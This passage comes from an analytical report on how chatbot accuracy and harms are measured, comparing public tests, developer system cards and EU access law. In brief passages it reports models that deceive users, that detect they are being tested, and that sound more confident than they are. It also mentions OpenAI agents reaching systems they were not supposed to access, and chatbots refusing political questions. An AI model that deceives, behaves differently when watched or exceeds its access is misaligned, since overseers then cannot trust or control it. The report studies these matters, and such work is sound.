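The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of claims, true or false, and the most likely explanation for the false ones is that a model runs short of accurate claims. The same model had very different error rates under different instructions, so a public body that tests the ordinary ChatGPT app learns little about a campaign's chatbot built on the same model.

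These results seem to conflict with the political-knowledge trial, where persuasive instructions had no detectable effect. But that trial was much smaller and mainly measured belief in a fixed list of factual statements. The model also argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The models in the 2025 study are old, but newer ones persuade at least as well as people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used systems up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which supports the idea that the advantage comes from volume.

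In one of the 2026 experiments, which measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the people in these studies had agreed to have a conversation, and few voters may want to spend ten minutes debating transport policy with a chatbot.

### What a trial leaves out

Random assignment also identifies only the effect of being assigned to a conversation, not the effect of what the conversation contained, as *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot will have very different conversations with it. In the medical trial, people who described their symptoms fully may already have known more about medicine, so comparing them with the others wouldn't show how much a full description helps.

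Most trials are also short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month after assigning some of them to a relationship-seeking AI. Compared with an AI that avoided relationships, it improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 points. A single session would not have shown that this boost faded with repetition, or that their psychological and social health did not improve.

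### Observed use, donated histories and surveys

Records of ordinary use show what people ask chatbots when researchers haven't set them a task. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed several collections of conversations and found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Topics included taxation, courts and state services as well as elections. But such records have no control group and don't cover what users do after they close the app.

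The companies hold the fullest records, but researchers can also ask users to donate theirs. Several chatbots let people download their past conversations, which volunteers can then pass to a university after removing anything private. Researchers can read exactly what users asked, how they followed up and what the chatbot answered, including a wrong pension age that the woman in Leeds never noticed. They can then ask her what she did next, which isn't in the company's logs.

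Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI, and they may delete the conversations about health or money that matter most. They may also donate too few conversations on a given topic. If 300 people donate 100 conversations each and one in 200 is about pensions, the researchers get only 150 pension conversations, some of them from the same person. That is enough to find recurring faults but not to measure rare ones.

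Surveys are the cheapest way to reach a representative sample, and they can cover habits that leave no record. But people can't report an error they didn't notice. In the institute's election survey, 87% of those who had used chatbots for politics considered them accurate, which shows that they trusted the chatbots but not whether the answers were correct. Self-reported learning has the same weakness. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that advises voters, and the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge were 2.4 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used one. The daily users may have learned more, or they may have given higher ratings because they like chatbots. Surveys also can't easily establish what people did. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers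 and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but these reports are weaker evidence than a donation or a doctor's record.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has tried to include people in the evaluation itself through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three types of testing for each application. Model testing uses scripted prompts to confirm what the application can do. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would.

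*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs and plan travel. These stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

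Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, give scores for three of the applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and expert marking of 196 sessions. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable for its task:

| | Travel planner | TV summaries | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts, marked by experts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
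| Red teaming, experts and testers combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field conversations, marked by experts | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field conversations, rated by the users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The meal planner did badly on scripted prompts but pleased its users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed faults, that the model may have struggled with automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The last two explanations fit the experts' scores better. On basic functionality, the experts gave the meal planner a risk score of 9.00 for the scripted prompts but only 1.88 for the field conversations. Users missing faults can't explain this difference, because experts assigned both scores. The pattern was reversed for the TV application, whose users were less satisfied than expected from the scripted test.

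The overall score is the worst score from the three types of test, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a few scripted prompts. NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no margins of error. NIST had expected field testing to produce a "large number of human interactions", but there were only 19 testers.

The field test also did not measure behaviour. Testers in NIST (2025) reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it or whether it contained an ingredient they couldn't eat. The pilot's main contribution is its design, which lets an evaluator see when scripted tests and real conversations give different results. NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type in September 2026.

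### What incident databases can count

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors did not learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into his treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation to see its answers.

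Incident databases collect cases like this, usually from press reports. They can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test. For example, a public body could turn the bromide case into a question for its next evaluation. If the report is sound, they can also show that a type of harm has happened at least once.

Their totals are much less useful, partly because almost anything can count as an "incident". The OECD's log records NewsGuard's August 2025 test as a single incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*. NewsGuard's analysts asked the questions, so the entry doesn't identify any member of the public who was misled. It groups 19 press articles about the test, and the AI that labels them classed one as a "hazard", meaning a possible future harm, and the others as harm that had already occurred. The same test would count as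 19 incidents in a database that counted articles and as none in one that required an identifiable victim.

Even with a consistent definition, researchers can't calculate the rate of harm from the total number of recorded incidents, because nobody knows how many harms went unreported or how many conversations took place. If a database recorded 100 incidents one year and 200 the next while chatbot use tripled, recorded incidents per conversation would have fallen by a third. The real rate of harm could still have risen if journalists had lost interest and reported a smaller share of harms.

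DeVerna and colleagues want a reporting system like the one for harmful drugs, and a right for users to retrieve their own health conversations. With that right, doctors could have read what ChatGPT told the man with bromide poisoning. The reporting system would reduce the number of missing cases, but it wouldn't show how many conversations took place in total.

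## How developers' own evaluations differ from public ones

Unlike outside researchers, the companies that run chatbots know how many conversations take place and can count the errors in a random sample of them. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe how the company tested them.

Developers' figures can differ greatly from public ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate of under 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, on questions about news and current events with web search on. Two months earlier, the broadcasters had reported significant issues in 36% of ChatGPT's answers about the news.

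### From 36% to under 1%

The gap is easier to understand if the measure and the model change one step at a time:

| Rate | What it describes | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Broadcasters' study: ChatGPT answers with any significant issue | |
| 20% | The same study: answers with a significant factual inaccuracy | Leaves out sourcing, context and other faults |
| 20.6% | OpenAI's test of GPT-4o: answers with at least one major factual error | Different questions and a machine grader |
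| 5.8% | OpenAI's later test of GPT-5.2 Thinking: answers with at least one major factual error | A newer model that reasons first, and a later version of the test |
| 0.8% | The same test: claims that were wrong | Counts claims instead of answers |

The 20.6% comes from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart the company published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The last two figures come from Aigazine, an AI news site that reported the December results. The figure of under 1% for news is probably also a share of claims, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines "hallucination rate" that way. Although only 0.8% of claims contain an error, 5.8% of answers contain a major one, so someone who asks 17 questions can expect about one such answer.

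The second and third rows describe the same model, GPT-4o, at about the same time, so they allow the closest comparison of methods:

| | Broadcasters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 common questions about the news | Prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations |
| Version | The free ChatGPT app | GPT-4o, alongside GPT-5 models not yet released |
| Search | The app's default | On |
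| Grader | Journalists who didn't know which assistant had answered | A language model with web access |
| Publication | The questions and detailed results, about four months later | Rates for each model on release day, without the questions |
| Response to a bad result | Publish it and press the company to act | Retrain, add a safeguard, delay the release or release anyway |

The match between 20% and 20.6% is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence, because differences between the two evaluations may have cancelled out. News changes quickly, which should have made the broadcasters' questions harder than average. But the broadcasters removed "significant" ratings that the evidence didn't support, while OpenAI thought its machine grader caught more errors than people did. The broadcasters also used only 30 questions, so their 20% has a margin of about ±4 points even if the correlation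 between answers to the same question is just 0.05.

The machine grader is the weakest part of OpenAI's test. People who independently checked claims the grader had extracted agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed. That may well be true, since the grader can look things up faster than a person. But the 25% disagreement rate is nearly twice the 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims that the grader marked wrong, though the two figures may not be comparable if the checked claims contained more errors than usual. OpenAI doesn't report the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately, so outsiders can't correct the 12.9% figure for the grader's mistakes.

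Comparisons between models in the same test are safer, because a strict or careless grader affects the results of both, though not always equally. In one such comparison, the fast GPT-5 model that answers most ChatGPT questions made a major error in 11.6% of responses, 44% fewer than GPT-4o.

### What the company can do that outsiders can't

OpenAI can sample its users' actual conversations, so it doesn't need a substitute for usage data. If thousands of people ask about their pension age, the company can find those questions as the users worded them and check how often the answers were wrong.

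A developer can also compare its test results with live use. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, on a fixed set of messages. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5, a drop of 64%. In early trials with some real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The similar declines are decent evidence that the fixed messages were a good stand-in for real ones.

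Developers can compare their test results with data from live use, but they have to decide which to believe when the two disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports a test in which simulated users held long, difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke the company's rules tripled, from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with real users, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the live experiments may have included too few dangerous conversations to show a change. The card doesn't give the number of such conversations. A public body with the same test result could have published it, but could not have checked it against live use.

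Developers' other big advantage is that they can test a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "deployment simulation", in which the company gives a new model tasks that its staff had already given to earlier ones. In a comparison of about 50,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In principle, a company could do the same with last month's pension questions and catch a mistake before anyone relied on it. The method is imperfect because models may detect that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 8.8% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

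A company can also change one component at a time to find out why a model fails. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on public sets of factual questions with search on and off. The reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as its predecessor, o3, in both settings, so better searching can't fully explain the improvement.

Some evidence is available only to developers. OpenAI had other models read the reasoning behind a large sample of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers in a pre-release trial, and estimated that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. Deception included inventing facts or citations and sounding more confident than the model's reasoning justified. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An outside tester could mark such an answer wrong but would have trouble telling whether the model had been unsure.

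### Political bias in ChatGPT's traffic

In October 2025 OpenAI used real traffic to estimate how often ChatGPT is politically biased. Its answer was less than 0.01% of all responses.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test using about 500 questions that the company wrote on 100 American political and cultural topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones.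 OpenAI also graded a sample of ordinary ChatGPT responses the same way.

OpenAI's figure of less than 0.01% for politically biased ChatGPT responses mostly reflects how people use ChatGPT. It is a share of all responses, including recipes, computer code and cover letters. If 1% of responses were political (a hypothetical figure), up to 1% of those could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

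OpenAI also doesn't give its full grading instructions, the size of the sample or the threshold at which a response counted as showing "signs" of bias. There must have been a threshold, because even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. To support a limit of 0.01%, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 responses with no biased ones, or a larger sample with a few. A grader that wrongly flagged one neutral response in 1,000 would have produced a rate of 0.1%, ten times the published limit. So either this grader almost never flags a neutral response, in which case it may also miss real bias, or somebody checked its flags.

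Outsiders could copy the design with their own questions but couldn't reproduce the 0.01% figure, because they have no sample of the traffic. The evaluation also left out answers that depend on web search, and GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers as well as other models'.

Outside research gives a different impression. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Both results could be right, since Hall's team asked people how they perceived political answers, while OpenAI used a machine to assess answers on all subjects. But the 0.01% figure reveals little about whether ChatGPT is fair when asked about immigration. Outside tests also have gaps. Brookings reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to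 answer in a test that used political quizzes. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests of this kind cover only a small part of what people ask.

### Tests that change between releases

In its system cards from August and December 2025, OpenAI reported factual errors on prompts that represented ordinary ChatGPT conversations. By August 2026 it was using three deliberately difficult sets: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. In September OpenAI used only the conversations with user-reported errors, and the contents list of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) shows only that test.

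The company says that error rates on these sets don't reflect normal use, so they are unsuitable for comparison with a public test. The change has a good technical reason, which is that difficult questions can show progress with far fewer answers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, confirming that an error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8% takes about 35,000 independent answers per model, while confirming a fall from 50% to 40% takes fewer than 400. But readers now have less information than in 2025 about how often ChatGPT is wrong.

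Testing models on user-reported errors can also exaggerate improvement. If two models are equally accurate but make mistakes on different questions, a test made up of the first model's mistakes will make the second look better. How much this affects the GPT-6 results depends on which earlier models users complained about. OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), noting that older models naturally do worse on attacks designed to defeat them.

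A developer can change how it runs a test without changing the test's description. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers contained a major error. Aigazine's figure for the same model in December was 7.3%. Over the same period, the share of the model's claims that were wrong fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. The same model would be unlikely to get so much worse on one measure and so much better on the other, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. The company warns readers not to compare safety scores across system cards for reasons like this.

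### Which results to report

The choice of comparison model also affects how large an improvement appears. In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, but in the system card it described the model's factual accuracy as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The December figures that Aigazine reported may explain the difference. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error in 5.8% of responses, 34% fewer than GPT-5.1's 8.8% but only 21% fewer than GPT-5's 7.3%. GPT-5.1 was apparently less accurate than GPT-5, which made the improvement look larger. The announcement also describes a test at the maximum reasoning setting, which most people don't use. For safety tests in the August 2026 card, OpenAI switched to the lowest setting, to reflect the vast majority of use.

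Developers do publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI keeps a public list of corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card, one of which fixed health scores that came from a wrongly configured test. So selective reporting doesn't mean that companies hide every bad result. The problem is that outsiders see what the company chose to include and have no list of everything it ran. (Whether the law can require more is a question of access, which comes next.)

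A company can also train a model towards its own test. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, then reported that sycophancy had fallen. The trials with real users make it less likely that the model had only learned to score well on the test. With GPT-5.2, the company admitted that two of its tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions came from the same data as the training, so they couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it wrote several tests after training had finished, so the model couldn't have been trained towards them.

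*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to get a good score, using the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Choosing which version to release after seeing several scores tends to inflate the published score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but that does not affect this statistical problem.

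If a company tests 27 versions that all have a true error rate of 10%, using 1,000 questions for each, chance will give each measured rate a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the lowest of the 27 measured rates will on average be about 8.1%, two standard errors below the true rate. The company could then announce that factual errors had fallen by nearly a fifth when nothing had improved. It could avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

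The site's operators replied that testing several versions helps companies pick the one people prefer, that the site publishes scores only for models the public can use, and that any advantage is small and shrinks as new votes come in after release. A researcher at Google DeepMind disputed the study's count for one of Google's model families. The point about new votes is a good one for a public leaderboard that keeps running, but it doesn't apply to a system card, where the score usually stays as it was on release day. In its factuality results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI doesn't say how many candidate versions it tried.

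### Where public tests are weaker

Public testers can't drop a bad result as quietly as developers can, and they test the product that people use. But they are slow, and a public body that takes four months to report will usually be describing a product that has changed. By the time the broadcasters published their results, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o in free ChatGPT. If the 44% improvement in OpenAI's own test carried over to news questions, ChatGPT's rate of serious factual errors had already fallen from 20% to about 11%. OpenAI publishes more often, with system cards in August, September and October 2026 and then the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

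Public evaluations use small samples. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, for instance, had 150 English answers from each model. OpenAI can use a machine grader to score answers to tens of thousands of prompts, but a larger sample doesn't correct a consistent bias in the grader.

Outsiders rarely learn the cause of an error, and this is the hardest weakness to overcome. The broadcasters could only guess why Gemini's sourcing was so poor, whereas Google could have looked up which pages its search tool had fetched and whether the model had used them. If a chatbot tells the woman in Leeds that her pension age is 66, an outside tester can report the mistake, but only the company can easily find out whether the search tool missed the government's table or the model misread it.

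### Combining the two

The simplest combination is to let outsiders test a company's model under conditions only the company can provide. Developers already do this for security. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested a version with its safeguards switched on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. None of this work concerned everyday factual errors, but it shows that a company can give outsiders special access without giving them the model itself.

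A public body could use the same arrangement for pensions or voting rules. It would write the questions, and the company would run them on the next version before release, with search on and then off. As with published questions, the body would need to hold some back from the company, which it could then test on the public app after release. If the two sets gave very different error rates, the body would know something was wrong with the company's run.

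Outside graders could also regrade a sample of the company's real traffic. If a company drew 1,000 random answers to factual questions and removed anything that identified the user, people could grade them in about 83 hours, at five minutes each. If 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about ±1.4 percentage points, assuming the answers were independent. This would test both the company's published error rate and its machine grader. The public body would have to set the sampling rule in advance and see how many answers the company had removed and why, because the company could lower its measured error rate by dropping unfavourable conversations. Some questions would make no sense without the personal details.

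No developer appears to have let a public body re-grade a random sample of its traffic for factual errors. OpenAI has done part of this by having people check its grader, but it organised the check itself.

Companies could take the more modest step of publishing how often people ask about each subject. Public bodies could then keep their own questions and graders, and weight their results by how often each subject comes up. Anthropic has already released one such number, the share of American conversations with Claude that ask for voting advice. Similar figures for pensions, benefits, health and news would let public bodies estimate how often people get a wrong answer, without revealing anything about individual users.

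## Access: what a public body can see and by what right

A developer is free to refuse all such cooperation. A public body without an agreement has the access of an ordinary customer, plus anything that a law entitles it to see. What it can measure depends on which kinds of access it gets:

| Access | What it permits | What it leaves impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Error rates for the product people use, checks on cited sources, false-claim tests, monitoring | Learning how often people ask each question, or why an answer was wrong |
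| API | Large question sets with many repeats | Saying what users of the app see, unless some questions also go through the app |
| Version without safety filters | Separating what the model can't answer from what a filter blocks | Estimating how often the public gets a bad answer |
| Usage data | Weighting error rates by real use, grading real answers, finding rare faults | Learning what users believed or did afterwards |
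| Internal documents and staff | An audit: causes of errors, unpublished tests, handling of complaints | Confirming that today's answers are right, without a separate test |

A public body with deeper access to a model still needs to test it through the public interface. If the body had the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but not the app's search tool and instructions, it couldn't tell what someone using the app would read.

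Developers provide versions of their models without safety filters mainly for security testing, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. These versions would have a narrower use in testing everyday questions. If a chatbot declines to say which voters need photo identification, the unfiltered version would show whether the model could answer correctly.

Usage data is the hardest kind to get. DeVerna and colleagues point out that companies offer no API for studying people's exchanges with a chatbot. People who look for signs of AI systems escaping human control face the same problem. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists internal API logs among the most revealing evidence, but outsiders have no access to those either.

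If one conversation in 2,000 is about the state pension, a public body that wants to grade 400 pension answers would need someone to search about 800,000 conversations. Nearly all of them would be irrelevant and many would be private, so the company couldn't just hand over a file. Realistically, the company would run the search, and the public body would need to check how it was done.

### Testing without permission

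Most of the public tests described so far needed only an account. But the consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted automated use for years, and the companies can slow down or close the account of anyone who breaks them. Testers can avoid that problem by typing the questions by hand, but a test with 900 questions and three answers to each would take one person 90 hours per chatbot, at two minutes an answer. Testers who don't have the time will ask fewer questions and get a wider margin of error.

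Closing a tester's account does more damage to monitoring than to a single test. If the account had an invented history, the tester loses that history and has to start again, and the results before and after may not be comparable. Hostile prompts are the most likely to trigger a closure because they look like misuse. If the tester drops them to protect the account, the results cover only the prompts that the company tolerates.

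Asking permission first also has a drawback, because a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently. The US Government Accountability Office tested chatbots covertly in 2026.

The legal risk depends on what the tester does. Sending ordinary questions by script mostly risks a breach of contract. Bypassing a technical block is riskier, because unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in both Britain and the United States, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no public-interest defence for researchers. Even a weak civil claim can be expensive to defend. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research critical of the platform. A Californian judge dismissed the case the following year, but a university group with a two-year grant may not want to spend a year defending a lawsuit.

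One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows set rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two, one legal and one technical. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the companies' rules for disclosing faults. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, and could let universities or other trusted organisations decide who qualifies, so that companies don't choose who evaluates them.

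Some of the reasons companies restrict access are good. A criminal looking for ways round the safeguards can claim to be a researcher. Automated questioning costs money, and a competitor can use the answers to train a rival model. The hidden instructions and search methods behind a product may be trade secrets, and users' conversations contain things they have told nobody else.

The weight of these reasons depends on the request. Privacy is a serious objection to handing over users' conversations, but it doesn't apply to a tester's own questions about pensions. A public body that tests everyday accuracy could also accept limits that would hamper a security researcher, such as a daily cap and a ban on trying to get dangerous material. It could register most of its accounts with the company and keep a few unregistered. If the two groups got clearly different answers, the company would need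 to explain why.

### Voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes

The government institutes get access by agreement with developers. The American institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST said they would give the institute access to major new models before and after release and allow joint research, but its announcement didn't include the texts. The British government's memorandum with OpenAI, published in July 2025, covers wider cooperation, including sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, and states that it is not legally binding.

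So the public knows that the institutes get early access, but not the detailed terms. Those would include how many days the testers have, whether the company must switch off its safeguards, and who can stop a finding from being published. (What an institute may give up in return for access is a question about its independence.)

It is unclear how a company would formally withdraw, but it probably wouldn't need to. No law in either country requires developers to submit models to the institutes, so a company could send its next model late. According to *Time* magazine, Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025.

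Nor do these agreements extend to a broadcaster or a university group that wants to test answers about the news.

### The EU AI Act: documents and evaluations

The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models without the provider's consent, under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to evaluate a model to check whether a provider is complying, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

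Rules in force since 10 August 2026, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, set out how such an evaluation would run. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can ask for API and internal access, as well as access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. It can also specify a minimum speed, so a provider couldn't comply with a connection too slow for testing. This goes further on technical access than anything the British and American institutes are known to have secured.

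The Act's obligations for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is €15 million instead of 3% of turnover. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left the power to evaluate in place. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still describes access through APIs and source code.

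The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

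In September, after OpenAI's agents had got into systems they were not supposed to reach, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These are warnings and questions, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92.

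Even an active AI Office might never check chatbots' answers about pensions. The Act's code of practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could cover a chatbot built to persuade voters with invented facts, but hardly an unintentional error about a pension age. Article 92 also applies to models, whereas many of the errors in public tests came from the search tool or from how the product used it. The answers to an Article 91 request go to the Commission, so a university group can't read them.

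### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is more promising for outside researchers because it gives some of them rights of their own. It was written for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). X's chatbot Grok was already under EU investigation by then (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

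The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Many people also use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unsettled how far the rules cover those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If it doesn't, researchers might have a right to data about a pension question that triggered a search but not about the same question answered without one. That would make it harder to compare the two answers, which is one of the best ways to find out why an answer was wrong.

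Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. One, Article 40(12), lets them ask the company directly for data that is publicly accessible on its interface. On a social network that means posts, but ChatGPT has hardly anything equivalent because its conversations are private. One could argue that an answer ChatGPT gives to any visitor without an account is publicly accessible. If regulators accepted that, the article could protect automated testing, which would be more useful to most public bodies than a file of old data.

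A December 2025 decision against X, the first under the Act to find a breach of the researchers' right, gives some support for this. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirmed that a platform can't use its contract terms to ban eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public pages automatically), use high prices to restrict research, or turn people away because of where they work or live.

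Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds, which could include the usage data that public testers lack. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, handles requests for data from the many platforms based there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must first consider whether public data would be enough. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU and that the request is proportionate.

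A university group could meet these conditions, but a public broadcaster would probably need a university partner, since its main business isn't research. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU, so a British university could apply. It would still have to study risks in the EU, which rules out a project on British pensions. Projects on elections, public health or media pluralism are much more likely to qualify.

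Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers without broad access may not know enough to specify what they need. OpenAI's system cards would help, since they mention the conversations in which users reported an error. A researcher could ask for the number of reported errors by subject and month, without the conversations themselves. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that no such records exist, or that a table of totals invades anyone's privacy.

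### How the researchers' right has worked so far

DeVerna and colleagues argue that "access rights on paper are not access in practice". The record up to September 2026 supports this general criticism in the case of non-public data.

AlgorithmWatch tried to use the right on 17 February 2024, the day it was supposed to take effect, with a request about chatbots ahead of that June's European elections. The detailed rules weren't ready. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says that the route opened 20 months later, long after the elections. AlgorithmWatch applied again in the first week, this time to find out how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI summaries.

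National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request, so they may have mistaken the application for an approval.

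Some delay is reasonable because the procedure is new and involves sensitive data. But a team that wants to compare chatbots' answers before an election must apply separately for each platform, and it needs to know roughly when to expect each decision.

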